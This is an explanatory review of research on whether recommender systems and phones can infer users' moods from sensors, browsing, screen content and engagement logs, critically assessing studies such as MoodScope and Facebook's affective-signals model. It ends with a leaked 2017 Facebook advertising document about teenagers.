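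The software identified whether people felt positive or negative with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for always answering "positive". The researchers tested it on people whose data it had not been trained on, which makes the result more impressive than if they had fitted the system to each user.

However, the amount of evidence is small. The researchers divided the browsing into 2,022 windows of 15 seconds and labelled each with the answer from the next report. There were only 120 reports, 26 of them negative, so about 17 windows on average shared each report. Those windows came from the same person within a few minutes and were probably similar, so the 2,022 windows provide far less evidence than 2,022 separate reports would.

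Of the 25 most informative features for valence, 14 described eye movements, blinking or squinting, six described the phone's motion and five described touch. A feed would need access to the phone's eye-tracking camera to use the eye features. But motion sensors alone were about 91 per cent accurate, and a phone can collect motion data without using the camera.

Such signals may not mean the same thing in other settings. In an earlier experiment for the same paper, participants looked at pictures and clips chosen to make them feel good or bad. When they felt good, they moved the phone more and made larger, heavier taps. Previous studies using repetitive tapping tasks, however, had suggested that positive feelings made people hold the phone more steadily. Software trained on one task and used on another might therefore mistake positive feelings for negative ones, or the reverse.

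That experiment also showed how hard it is to predict feelings from content. The researchers chose clips already tested for their emotional effect, yet 35 per cent of sessions with supposedly negative videos did not produce the intended feeling. Some participants found the clips exciting or became curious about the story.

Later work on scrolling has attempted finer distinctions than positive and negative. *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Gebhardt and colleagues that distinguished up to eight emotional states while people scrolled, and in which behaviour alone was enough for reliable detection. This is encouraging for detecting short-lived emotions, but it does not establish that the same signals reveal a mood that began before the person opened the app.

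### Skin, faces and likes

Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly, which makes it a common measure of arousal. In *Disrupting the browsing experience*, Hübner, Thalmann and Henseler (2025) recorded it while 64 people scrolled through a mock Instagram feed of 29 posts. Software also classified their facial expressions as positive, negative or neutral.

Neither measure predicted which posts people liked. Differences between people accounted for about 85 per cent of the variance in liking. Some participants liked many posts, while 28 per cent liked none. A recommender that treated a rare like and a routine one as equal evidence of pleasure would infer the feelings of many of these users incorrectly.

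The result doesn't rule out a connection, because the estimate for skin conductance was so imprecise that it was compatible with a large effect in either direction. The feed was also unpersonalised and contained strangers' posts, so it may have produced fewer strong feelings than a real one. Hübner and colleagues point out that people often press "like" out of habit or courtesy, which would weaken the connection in real feeds too.

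Faces were mostly neutral during the experiment, but the researchers caution that a neutral face does not mean a person feels nothing. Psychologists disagree about how much faces reveal. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, concluded that people scowl when angry more often than chance, but that they also express anger in other ways and scowl for other reasons. Cowen, Sauter and colleagues (2019) replied in *Mapping the Passions* that the debate had concentrated on six basic emotions, and that people can distinguish dozens from the face, voice and body. Their argument gives little support to software that sorts people's expressions into three categories from the face alone.

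### Why ordinary recommenders lack body signals

The Tsinghua students had to keep their heads and bodies as still as possible so that movement would not spoil the EEG. Even in a laboratory, Hübner and colleagues excluded 18 people because of poor skin readings and 17 because of poor face tracking. Most people don't wear EEG sensors while using a video app. Some wear smartwatches, but Ahmed and colleagues note that wrist sensors predict feelings less well in daily life than in the laboratory, because wearers move around and sometimes take them off.

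Researchers gave 21 people an inexpensive smartwatch for a week and tried to predict, before each social media session, whether the person would regret it more than usual. Predictions based on phone data, such as the time and the apps used beforehand, had an AUC of 0.732. Adding data from the watch raised it to 0.740. Regret is a judgement about how someone spent their time, not a mood, but the tiny gain suggests that a watch may add little to what a phone already records.

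Sensor readings also differ between people. *Measuring affective state* combined data from a sensor ring with records of phone use in daily life. Estimates from models trained on a person's own earlier data had an average correlation of 0.28 with reported valence and 0.36 with arousal. Models did significantly worse on people they had not been trained on, so a company could not expect a model developed on volunteers to work equally well for everyone.

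Consumer EEG headbands remove some of the practical obstacles. *EE-Motion* (Roccotelli, Aghilar and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender that connects to one through a web browser. The listener first chooses up to ten favourite songs. The system then uses the headband's four sensors to estimate valence and arousal, updating both eight times a second. For valence, it compares slow "alpha" activity on the left and right of the forehead. For arousal, it divides faster "beta" activity by alpha activity. It ranks songs using both estimates and the listener's favourites.

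The system keeps up with the headband, and in tests its live versions ranked songs about as well as the ordinary versions of the same models. Roccotelli and colleagues describe the two measures as proxies, not validated emotion recognition, and they did not test whether listeners felt that the songs suited their mood. A visitor without a headband can drag a cursor to a point on the chart instead. The recommender treats that point the same way, and it would work just as smoothly with EEG readings unrelated to how the listener felt.

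## Daily-life studies that predict mood from phone and browsing data

To study moods that may start before someone opens an app, researchers follow people through ordinary days, logging their phone use and repeatedly asking how they feel. The first results were very good, but most later studies have fallen well short of them.

### MoodScope

In *MoodScope*, LiKamWa, Liu and colleagues (2013) set out to build a mood sensor that needed no camera, microphone or wearable device. They recruited 32 iPhone users aged 18 to 29, most of them students and most in Beijing. For two months, an app asked participants to rate their mood at least four times a day on two five-point scales, for pleasure and "activeness" (valence and arousal). Another program logged their calls, texts, emails, app use, web visits and locations.

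The researchers tried to predict each day's average rating. The 128 inputs for each day were the person's two previous daily moods and summaries of the last three days of phone use, such as the share of calls that went to each of the person's ten most frequent contacts. For each user, a search procedure started with no inputs and added the most useful remaining one at each step, stopping when another would have made the predictions worse. It kept 16 inputs on average.

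LiKamWa and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within half a point of the day's true average on a five-point scale. A general model, trained on other people's data, was accurate on 66 per cent of days, while models trained on the user's own data were accurate on 93 per cent. Moods clustered in a small part of the scale, with 78 per cent of pleasure ratings either "neutral" or "pleased", and the researchers report that always guessing a user's own average, without using any phone data, would have been accurate on 73 per cent of days. The general model did worse than this guess, though it had none of the user's mood reports to learn from. The best evidence that phone use reveals changes in mood was therefore the personal models' improvement over the guess, from 73 to 93 per cent.

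### Why the personal models looked so accurate

Each personal model had about 60 days of data and 128 possible inputs, so some inputs will match a person's mood by luck. If all 128 were random numbers, the best one would typically have a correlation of about 0.35 with 60 days of mood ratings, enough to explain 12 per cent of the variance. The search would then look for another input that happened to fit what the first had missed, and so on. A model built this way is overfitted and will do badly on new days.

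LiKamWa and colleagues tried to guard against this with leave-one-out cross-validation. They fitted a model to 59 days, used it to predict the remaining day, and repeated this until every day had been left out once. This gives a reliable estimate of accuracy only if the researchers choose the inputs without using the left-out day. But the search apparently compared inputs by their error on those same left-out days, because it stopped when the error rose, and adding an input to a regression never raises the error on the days used for fitting. If so, the 93 per cent is the best result of a long search, not a test on fresh data. Leaving out one day at a time also lets the model learn from days after the one it predicts, which would be impossible on a working phone.

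*Mobile Phone-Based Unobtrusive Ecological Momentary Assessment of Day-to-Day Mood* (Asselbergs, 2016) repeated the experiment with 33 Dutch students, 27 of whom provided enough data to analyse. The students rated their mood five times a day for six weeks while an app logged calls, texts, screen use, apps, movement and photographs. The analysis used the same kind of search on 53 inputs, but limited each model to eight and tested it on days not used to build it.

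Depending on the mood scale, 54 to 76 per cent of the phone-based models' predictions were within half a point of the true score, compared with 62 to 85 per cent for guessing each student's average. During the search, the error seemed to fall with every input added, so the models appeared to improve even though they were less accurate than guessing the average.

A more realistic test used only the days so far to predict the next one. Early in the study, the phone-based models were accurate an estimated 10 to 21 percentage points less often than simply predicting the average. The gap narrowed on some measures as data accumulated, but it had not closed after six weeks.

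The Dutch app did not collect emails, browsing or location, and the study was shorter than MoodScope and excluded four volunteers with severe depressive symptoms, whose moods might have varied more. These differences could explain why the phone data added little. They don't explain why the models did worse than predicting the average mood, since a model can match that average by giving uninformative inputs no weight. Asselbergs attributes the worse results to overfitting, which seems right.

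A larger analysis, *The accuracy of passive phone sensors in predicting daily mood*, used data from 271 Android users in BRIGHTEN, a remote trial of depression treatments. Participants answered a two-question depression screen each day. For the whole sample, models based on phone data had a median R² of about zero.

Models built for individual participants did better. Their AUC was above 0.5 for 80.6 per cent of participants and above 0.8 for 11.8 per cent, and the most useful input was how much people moved around. If phone data held no information about mood, only about half of these models would have scored above 0.5, so there was probably a weak signal for many people. The 11.8 per cent are harder to interpret because, among hundreds of models with limited data, some will score well by luck. A fair test would check whether the same people's moods remained predictable in later weeks.

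### How much a person's average explains

For Ruth and her brother, the person-mean baseline explained 77 per cent of the variance without detecting any change in mood. How much it explains depends largely on how far apart people's average moods are. Suppose one person reports moods of 1, 2 and 3 on successive days and another reports 5, 6 and 7. The overall average is 4, and the six reports' squared distances from it add up to 28. If the forecast is always each person's own average, 2 for the first and 6 for the second, the squared errors add up to 4. The forecast therefore explains 24/28, or 86 per cent, of the variance.

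If the second person had reported 2, 3 and 4 instead, their moods would have risen just as much from day to day, but predicting each person's average would have explained only 27 per cent of the variance. A high R² may therefore reflect only a mix of cheerful and gloomy participants.

A more informative measure is how much of the baseline's unexplained variance a model can explain. In the first example, the baseline leaves 14 per cent unexplained, so a model that raised R² from 86 to 93 per cent would explain half of the ups and downs within each person, an excellent result. A model with an R² of 80 per cent, although that sounds high, would do worse than the baseline and be useless for detecting changes in mood.

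### Phone and watch sensing in 2026

Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, surveyed 133 adults in the St Louis area five times a day for two weeks about how they had felt in the last hour. Participants rated four negative feelings (sad, sluggish, worried and frustrated) and four positive ones (content, calm, happy and enthusiastic) from 1 to 7. Their phones recorded location, calls, and when the screen was on or off. The researchers set aside each person's last four reports, covering about a day, for the test.

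| Information used in the forecast | Negative affect, R² | Positive affect, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Person's own average | 40.2% | 36.1% |
| Phone data from an unidentified person | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| Phone data and the person's identity | 36.6% | 34.8% |
| Person's past reports, without phone data | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| All of these | 45.2% | 32.5% |

Only the full model predicted negative affect better than the baseline by a statistically significant margin. It explained 5 percentage points more of the variance, or about 8 per cent of what the baseline had left unexplained. The average error fell from 0.66 to 0.62 points on the seven-point scale. For positive affect, the full model did not improve significantly on the baseline.

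Even the gain for negative affect may be slightly inflated, because Zhu and colleagues tried six time windows with two ways of labelling places and reported the combination that did best on the test data. Some of the gain may also come from the full model's design rather than the phone's sensors, since the model that used only past reports had a different design.

The study also checked each phone measure separately against changes in a person's affect. People tended to feel worse after making more calls and better after spending time in a wider variety of places, but all these associations were tiny. None of the screen measures had a reliable association with either kind of affect. Screen time and unlocks are the measures closest to a recommender's records, so this result is discouraging for inferring mood from how long people use an app.

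Patients with anxiety or depression might be easier to study, because their negative feelings are stronger. In *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect*, Hammelrath, Rane and colleagues (2026) followed 242 people who were about to start therapy at clinics in Berlin. The patients reported their negative affect eight times a day for two weeks, while a smartwatch recorded their heart rate, steps and activity, and their phones recorded their location. After adding the time of day and the weather, the researchers had almost 20,000 reports with matching data.

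The patients' own averages explained 51.2 per cent of the variance in later reports. The best model, which combined sensor data with an adjustment for each patient, explained 52.0 per cent. Its average error was 0.596 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.600 for the averages. The best sensor model without information about the individual patient explained about 1 per cent.

Hammelrath and colleagues kept 24 patients out of the training data to imitate new users. Models that used none of these patients' mood reports explained almost none of the variance in their moods. When the researchers used the first 80 per cent of each new patient's reports, that patient's average report explained 28.7 per cent of the variance in the rest. A neural network that also used sensor data explained 29.3 per cent, but its average error was slightly larger. A company that adopted this method would therefore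 have to ask each new user for many mood reports, and would then gain little from the sensors.

Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, collected almost 24,000 sets of answers from 245 people with depression who wore Apple Watches. They trained models on 195 of these people and tested the models on the other 50. Their only inputs were measures such as heart rate, movement, surrounding noise and sleep, with no personal reports. The models had to infer whether a person gave any answer above "not at all" to questions about feelings such as sadness and stress, and how the person answered six yes-or-no questions about things like motivation and pleasure.

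The models beat chance on 12 of the 15 questions, but only slightly, with AUCs between 0.54 and 0.59 (0.57 for sadness). They failed to detect whether people felt happy, felt lonely or were putting effort into planning something. When the researchers compared only people who were "extremely" sad with people who were "not at all" sad, the AUC rose to 0.71. Strong feelings may be easier to detect, although they are also rarer.

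Some of this success may come from differences between people rather than changes in their mood. Akre-Bhide and colleagues note that one of the most influential inputs, the energy the body uses at rest, may have allowed the models to infer a person's sex. If one group reports sadness more often, a model can beat chance by identifying members of that group, without detecting when any of them is sad. The study has no person-mean comparison to separate differences between people from changes within each person.

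### What a platform has that these studies lacked

Almost all of this evidence comes from phone and watch sensors. None of these researchers had a platform's own logs of what each person watched, liked and skipped, so their weak results don't directly show whether YouTube or TikTok could infer mood from such logs.

A video platform has more detailed data than Zhu and colleagues, who recorded when a screen was on but not what was on it. The platform logs every video and how the viewer responded. It can also collect months of data from millions of people, while most mood studies last two weeks to two months.

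But a platform records less of the rest of a person's life. In MoodScope, the search most often selected calls and the types of app people used as inputs, and in BRIGHTEN the most useful input was movement between places. A video app would have no record that Ruth's brother had phoned, or that she had stayed at home all weekend. Better records of viewing might make up for this. To find out, researchers would need to match a platform's logs with users' mood reports and compare the resulting forecasts with each user's average mood. Studies of browsing and screen content come closer to this test because they record what people saw.

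### Browsing histories

*Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024) reports four studies with 1,145 participants in total. In the first, 287 people browsed the web for 20 minutes a day over five days and submitted their browsing histories. In the second, 447 people browsed for 30 minutes on one day. The researchers scored the text of each page with a lexicon, a list of words rated for how positive or negative they are. Participants answered questionnaires about symptoms of mental illness, and many of them also rated their mood just before and after browsing.

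People who read more negative pages reported more symptoms, with correlations of 0.13 in the first study and 0.14 in the second. People in a worse mood before browsing read more negative pages, with a correlation of −0.10 between mood and page negativity in the second study. Those who read more negative pages also felt worse afterwards, even after the researchers adjusted for their earlier mood. The results for positive text were less consistent.

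These links are real but provide a very weak basis for inferring mood. With a correlation of 0.10, if you used the negativity of someone's reading to guess whether their mood was above or below the median, you would be right about 53 times out of 100. In the second study, each person browsed only once, so the correlation describes differences between people and does not show that a given person's browsing changes on worse days.

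The third study tested whether what people read online affects their mood and whether their mood affects what they choose to read. Kelly and Sharot asked 55 people to read two negative web pages and 47 others to read two neutral ones. The negative pages made people feel clearly worse. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages chose more negative pages than the others did.

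The difference in later browsing was moderate, at 0.44 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had read the negative pages would have the more negative browsing about 62% of the time. Ordinary mood changes would probably be even harder to detect, because the researchers had deliberately lowered that group's mood and measured the effect immediately. The later browsing may also have had a simpler cause than mood. For example, someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity.

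Kelly and Sharot then tried to use these findings to help people. They showed 109 people real search results and asked them to choose which pages to read. About half saw a label beside each result, on a scale from "feel worse" to "feel better". The people who saw labels chose fewer negative pages than the people who didn't, though the difference was only just statistically significant. They did not clearly choose more positive pages.

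In a follow-up, 200 new participants all saw labels and rated their mood after each page. They chose positive pages 48 per cent of the time and negative ones 24 per cent, and felt better after reading the more positive pages. The study had no comparison group without labels, so it can't establish that the labels improved anyone's mood overall. The labels may also have influenced the ratings, since people who expect a page to make them feel better may be more likely to report that it did. A company could still offer such labels without inferring anyone's mood, because they describe the page and leave the choice to the reader. Kelly and Sharot advise against labelling pages by feeling alone, since unpleasant information about smoking, for example, could save a reader's life.

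### Screenshots and screen text

Kelly and Sharot's method excluded most social media because the researchers could not retrieve password-protected pages. A project at Stanford avoided this problem by taking a screenshot every five seconds while a phone was in use. *Daily Affect Fluctuations in Phone Screen Content Predict Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* (Kelly, Chi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 111 million of these screenshots, collected from 145 adults over up to a year. Software rated the valence and arousal of each screenshot, and participants completed questionnaires about depression and anxiety every two weeks.

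People tended to report more depressive symptoms in the next questionnaire when their screen content had been more negative than usual for them. The link was strongest for content that was both negative and low in arousal. People whose screen content was generally more negative than other people's were not more depressed. The person-mean problem does not arise here because the link concerns changes within each person.

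The relationship also varied greatly between people. The average slope linking the valence of screen content to depressive symptoms was −0.36, but the standard deviation of the slopes was 1.74. If the slopes follow a bell curve, about 42 per cent of people would have a positive slope, meaning that they had more symptoms when they saw more positive content. A company that applied the average slope to everyone would get the direction of the relationship wrong for many users.

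The questionnaires asked about the previous two weeks, so they measured something that changes more slowly than mood on a single evening. They also covered some of the same days as the screenshots, so a link between the two could arise because people who already felt low sought out gloomier content. Kelly and colleagues have good evidence that screen content and mental health change together, but they did not test whether the content reveals how someone feels at a given moment.

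In a small study, *Inferring a Mobile User's Valence and Arousal through On-Screen Text Analysis*, Džubur and Pejović (2025) tested whether mood can be inferred from on-screen text. After someone had used their phone for five minutes without a break, the AV-Sense app asked them to rate their current valence and arousal on a grid from −3 to 3. It also saved the text shown on the screen during those five minutes, except in messaging and banking apps. Twelve people, mostly university students, gave 787 reports over two weeks. Instagram, YouTube and Reddit supplied the most text, so the study comes closer than most to sampling people's moods while they use a feed.

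The researchers gave the text to GPT-5-nano, a small language model from OpenAI, and asked it to estimate how the person felt. One version of the prompt included a few of the person's earlier texts with their ratings, and the other gave written rules, such as treating positive language as a sign of higher valence. For comparison, they used each person's own average rating as the prediction.

Ten participants had enough data for the test. The average predicted valence with the smallest error, or tied for the smallest, for seven of them, and did the same on arousal for eight. The mean valence error across the ten was 1.10 points for the average, 1.22 for the written rules and 1.35 for the earlier examples. The language model did clearly better than the average for a few participants, but each had few test reports, so this could easily be luck.

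Džubur and Pejović also compared the tone of the text with the ratings. More positive text went with slightly higher valence (a correlation of 0.14), while the intensity of the text had no relationship with arousal. The weak correlation suggests that the model's mistakes in judging tone were not the main problem. A cheerful person can have a sad post on screen, and a stronger model would only recognise the post's tone more reliably. But a stronger model might find clues other than tone, such as a search for flights to a funeral, and it could use weeks of text instead of five minutes.

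Other researchers have given language models numerical phone data. *Leveraging LLMs to Predict Affective States via Smartphone Sensor Features* (2024) describes a study of Australian students in which the inputs included app use, typing, screen unlocks and location. The students reported their feelings at the end of each week, so even a perfect prediction would not have shown how a student felt on a particular evening.

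### Reports during and after social media sessions

Ruensuk and colleagues obtained the best results among the studies of people browsing a feed, but they ran their study in a quiet office. Ahmed and colleagues ran their smartwatch study in daily life and had participants report on 1,445 sessions on their own social media accounts. The study measured regret rather than mood, but it tests whether session length, one of the easiest signals to record, reveals how a person felt about the session.

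People tended to regret longer sessions more, but the gap between how long they had meant to stay and how long they thought they had stayed predicted regret about twice as strongly. When the researchers included both predictors in one model, the effect of session length fell by half. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which wanted and unwanted sessions can be equally long.

A platform can record how long someone stays, but it has to ask how long they meant to stay. Participants in this study reported their intentions after the session, and those who regretted it may have been more inclined to say they had meant to stop earlier. That could make the gap between intended and actual time look like a better predictor than it is. An earlier study by Lukoff and colleagues, which Ahmed and colleagues review, supports the main finding with a much larger sample. Across 86,402 sessions of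 app use, duration did not predict how meaningful or problematic people found a session. Whether they had opened the app for a purpose or out of habit mattered more.

Phone records show some of the circumstances that predicted regret. People regretted sessions more if they were at night or came after using a productivity app, and in interviews some described turning to social media to put off an unwanted task. A phone's operating system can detect the switch from a spreadsheet to a video app, but the video app usually records only that someone has opened it.

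Prediction also worked much better for some people than for others. The researchers treated an AUC of 0.70 as the minimum for a useful tool. Of the 19 participants with enough watch data, only five reached it before the watch data was added. Adding that data left the number at five but changed which participants reached the minimum. A company that wanted to warn users before a session they were likely to regret would therefore have to check whether its predictions worked for each user, which would again mean asking people how they felt.

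## What platforms have built to predict emotional reactions

Platforms have the viewing records that the daily-life studies lacked, and Facebook has published a detailed account of using such records to predict feelings. In *Affective Signals in a Social Media Recommender System*, Dwivedi-Yu, Wang and colleagues (2022) tried to predict the emotional response a post would produce in a particular reader, so that the recommender could use it in ranking. They did not try to detect the reader's existing mood. They also decided against detecting the feelings of the post's writer, which they considered "ethically questionable".

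### Fifteen feelings and where the labels came from

The researchers wanted a list of feelings short enough for people to apply consistently. They settled on adoring, connected, constructively angered, destructively angered, entertained, excited, grateful, informed, inspired, neutral, relaxed, saddened, scared, surprised and touched. Psychologists would not count some of these, such as "informed", as emotions. Anger has two entries because it can mean opposite things for ranking. Someone angered by news of a hospital closure may want to read more about it, while someone angered by spam does not.

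To train a model, the researchers needed examples of posts and the feelings they produced. They took some from what readers had done in the previous 90 days, including reactions such as "haha" and "sad", shares, clicks on links, hides and reports. They took others from comments, using software that searched for phrases like "This is so cute". It used 23 sentence patterns and 163 keywords, and produced 4 million labels. To check the software's labels, the researchers asked three people to label each of 6,000 posts. For 94 per cent of the posts, at least two of the three agreed with at least one of them.

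The company also paid annotators, five per post, to label almost 820,000 English-language posts containing text and images. They answered the question "How might someone feel after seeing the following post?" by choosing up to three feelings. The average correlation between one annotator's choices and the others' was 0.52, so people agreed only moderately even about how a typical reader would feel.

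Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues considered asking users how posts made them feel, but rejected the idea as intrusive and potentially unreliable. They instead trained the model on button presses, comments and strangers' guesses, so the training data included no users' own accounts of how they felt about a post they had just read in their feed.

### How closely reactions match the labels

The researchers compared readers' reactions with the annotators' labels for the same posts:

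| Readers' action | Annotators' label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "Haha" | Entertained | 0.41 |
| "Sorry" | Saddened | 0.36 |
| "Anger" | The two kinds of angered | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| "Anger" | Scared | 0.16 |
| "Support" | Saddened | 0.14 |
| Shares, link clicks, hides and other negative feedback | Any feeling | Below 0.042 |

Even the strongest of these links, between "haha" and "entertained", explains only 17 per cent of the variance. The anger button's link with fear was about as strong as the weaker of its two links with anger. The meaning of a reaction also depends on the situation. According to the paper, a "sorry" reaction may express sympathy for a friend or come from someone who is upset and never wants to see such a post again.

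Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues suggest that the correlations for shares and hides in the bottom row may be low because these actions were rare, with fewer than 1,000 cases. The low correlations therefore don't prove that shares and hides are unrelated to feelings. Rarity alone can greatly reduce a correlation. For example, if readers shared 1,000 of the 820,000 posts and annotators labelled 30 per cent of all posts "informed", the correlation between sharing and the label would be only about 0.05, even if every shared post had that label.

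Facebook has some direct reports of feelings, because people can attach a status such as "feeling sad" to their posts. The researchers compared these with the annotators' guesses about how readers would feel. Posts marked "feeling sad" often seemed likely to sadden readers (a correlation of 0.50), but the link was much weaker for excitement (0.12) and gratitude (0.11). The poster's feelings are therefore a poor substitute for the audience's. In principle, a company could also use these statuses to test whether people's viewing changes when they say they feel sad, but the test would cover only people who announce their feelings, and only the moments when they choose to.

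### Why the personalised model left out anger, sadness and fear

The annotators had judged how most people would feel, but the recommender needed predictions for individuals, so the researchers assumed that a user who liked or loved a post had felt whatever positive feeling the annotators had labelled it with. When Ruth likes the dog video and annotators have labelled it "entertained", the data record that Ruth was entertained. That is a reasonable guess, but she might also like a cousin's engagement photograph, labelled "excited", out of politeness, and the data would record that she was excited.

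The assumption fails for negative feelings. People press "like" on a post about a friend's bereavement to show support, and a like on an infuriating news story doesn't show that the person felt angry. The researchers had no other way to tell which users a post had angered, saddened or scared, so they removed those labels before training and left the problem to future work. The model still learned to predict whether someone would press the "sad" or "angry" button, but not whether they would feel that way.

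The system was therefore least informative about the feelings that matter most on Ruth's bad evening. It could predict that a post about losing a parent would be "touching", but it had no category for posts that would make her feel worse.

### From two towers to 32 numbers

The model predicts the remaining feelings and the recorded actions, 23 outcomes in all. For each outcome, the researchers took a million examples, half of them positive. The model has a "two-tower" design, with one neural network for the post and another for the user. The post tower processes the text, any words in images, and a transcript if there is a video. The user tower processes information including the person's interests, statistics about their network and the text of their profile. A third network combines the towers' outputs to predict all 23 outcomes.

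The researchers fed the post tower's embedding, the 32 numbers it produces for each post, into another model that Facebook already used in ranking. That model predicts how a user would answer a survey question about whether they want to see a post. Few people answer such surveys, so the model had relatively little training data and could benefit from what the post tower had learned from the larger data set. Facebook did not rank posts directly by the predicted feelings, because a feeling alone does not show whether a post should go higher or lower.

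The researchers also tried adding the user tower's output but left it out because it improved the results only marginally. The 32 numbers therefore describe only the post, and would be the same for Ruth on a cheerful evening, Ruth after her brother's call, and her neighbour. Ruth's interests still affect the ranking through the rest of the survey model. Including the user tower would have done little to capture her mood, since interests and profile text stay the same when someone receives bad news.

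### The test on 20 million users

On about 1.5 million past survey responses, the embedding closed more than 8 per cent of the gap between the survey model's AUC and a perfect score of 1. The paper does not give the AUC, but closing 8 per cent of the gap would, for example, raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77.

The researchers then ran a 14-day experiment with more than 20 million users, comparing the survey model with and without the embedding. Users in the test group saw over 0.6 per cent less content of the kinds Facebook tries to limit, such as misinformation and pleas for likes. They also gave about 0.4 per cent more likes, or one extra like for someone who normally gives 250 in two weeks. The embedding became the most important input to the survey model, and the gains generally lasted after Facebook extended its use to more people.

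These improvements are useful for a company of Facebook's size, and they are good evidence that a post's emotional character helps predict whether people want to see it. But the experiment didn't collect users' reports of how they felt, so the improvements aren't evidence that the model predicted feelings correctly. The embedding could also have helped by capturing other qualities of a post, such as whether it was spam.

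Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues end by asking how reactions to individual posts combine into a feeling about a whole session, a question they could not answer.

### Clicking without interest

Other teams have used behaviour to look for dissatisfaction that ordinary engagement measures miss. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines "tolerance", in which people open something that looks appealing, find that they don't want it, and carry on for a while anyway. Two surveys, conducted through a Chinese website for software developers, received 5,556 and 2,879 valid responses. Of the respondents, 94 per cent had hesitated over a recommendation. When they had spent a long time on something and then realised it did not interest them, 59 per cent felt frustrated or annoyed, or felt that they had wasted their time. If this kept happening, 70 per cent said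 they would eventually leave a platform, although people often don't do what they predict in a survey.

The researchers next looked for tolerance in public logs. On the shopping site Taobao, they measured it by counting clicks on products that the person did not then buy, save or add to a basket. On Kuaishou, they measured it using view percentages below the person's own average. On both platforms, people who showed more tolerance one week were more likely to become less active the next.

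These measures probably don't isolate frustration. Many of a person's viewings fall below their own average, even on days when they enjoy everything. People also tend to finish a smaller share of long videos, so the measure partly reflects length. If Ruth stopped halfway through a video because her brother called, the log would record it as tolerance. Someone who is losing interest in an app for reasons unrelated to the unwanted videos may also watch less of each video before they leave the app.

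A live experiment on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users was a better test, because the researchers changed how the recommender learned. It had previously treated every click as a sign of interest. In the new version, a click counted fully only if the person then watched more than their usual percentage. For two groups of users, the recommender treated the other clicks as signs of no interest. For two more groups, it treated them as weak signs of interest, by training the model to minimise:

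loss = −Σ log *p* (interested clicks) − Σ *β* log *p* (tolerated clicks) − Σ log(1 − *p*) (no click)

Here *p* is the model's predicted probability of interest in an item. The weight *β* lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the further a viewing falls below the person's average. With a *β* of 0.3, a tolerated click pushes the prediction up only 30 per cent as strongly as an interested one.

Each group contained 80,000 people, and each test lasted seven days:

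| Group | How the recommender treated tolerated clicks | Change in next-day return | Change in time on platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No interest | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| 2 | No interest | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| 3 | Weak interest | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| 4 | Weak interest | +0.58% | −1.77% |

The daily change in returning users ranged from a fall of 1.82 per cent to a rise of 2.70 per cent. By a standard test on the daily figures, no single group's improvement is distinguishable from chance. But return rates rose in 21 of the 28 daily results across the four groups. If rises and falls were equally likely, 21 or more rises would occur less than 1 per cent of the time, so the effect is probably real, though small.

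In three of the groups, people spent less time on the platform but came back slightly more often. Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts this pattern when a feed becomes less moreish. Zou and colleagues suggest that people had not valued the lost minutes. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure satisfaction or regret. The researchers warn that inferring "negative emotions" from behaviour risks overinterpreting it.

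### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta has tried to fill the same gap by asking users. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey shown after randomly chosen videos in a feed, including ones people had skipped. Meta asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like that one. It collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. It asked other users one of two more familiar questions, either whether the video matched their interests or whether it had been worth their time.

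The researchers then predicted whether each person would return the next day. A model that used the person's activity over the past month, their activity that day and facts about the video was right 78 per cent of the time. Adding the person's answer to the question about returning raised this to 83 per cent and raised the AUC from 0.830 to 0.860. Among people with little recorded activity, the AUC rose more, from 0.630 to 0.700. The answers about interest and time well spent did not significantly improve the predictions for either group.

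Bakhshi and colleagues also measured how much the survey answers overlapped with likes, watch time and other engagement signals. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It was below 0.15 for every signal, which they take as evidence that the answers are substantially independent of engagement. But mutual information is always low for rare actions. In the VK log, people shared only 6.4 videos per 1,000 views. At that rate, the mutual information between sharing and a survey answer could not exceed about 0.06 bits, even if the answer predicted every share perfectly. The improvement in predicting who returned is stronger evidence that the survey adds new information.

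Since Meta can't survey everyone about every video, it trained a model to predict survey answers from behaviour and content. The recommender raised a video's score when the model predicted a positive answer with high confidence and lowered it when a negative answer was likely. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent, or about one extra session in every 3,300. The margin of error was almost as large as the increase. Taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 per cent and content reports by 1.36 per cent.

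None of the three survey questions is about mood, and people can intend to return to an app that doesn't improve theirs. But the study shows that a platform can collect tens of thousands of answers in two months without interrupting any one person often. If Meta asked "How do you feel right now?" in the same way, and asked each participant several times, it would have the mood reports it needs to test whether mood can be inferred from its logs.

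### The 2017 document about teenagers

Public claims that platforms already detect mood rely heavily on a 23-page Facebook document that the newspaper *The Australian* obtained in 2017. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), Facebook confirmed that the document was real. It reportedly described how advertisers could reach people as young as 14 at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". SFist (2017) reported that two of Facebook's Australian executives wrote the document and that it was part of a pitch to a major bank.

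The leaked Facebook document apparently listed feelings such as "stressed", "defeated", "anxious" and "worthless". IBTimes UK's *Facebook targeting 'insecure' children and young people, leaked secret document reveals* says that Facebook monitored posts and pictures in real time to find these feelings, and SiliconANGLE says it also monitored interactions and internet activity. Posts and pictures can reveal much more about mood than clicks or watch time, because a teenager who writes "I feel like a failure" is almost stating their mood directly.

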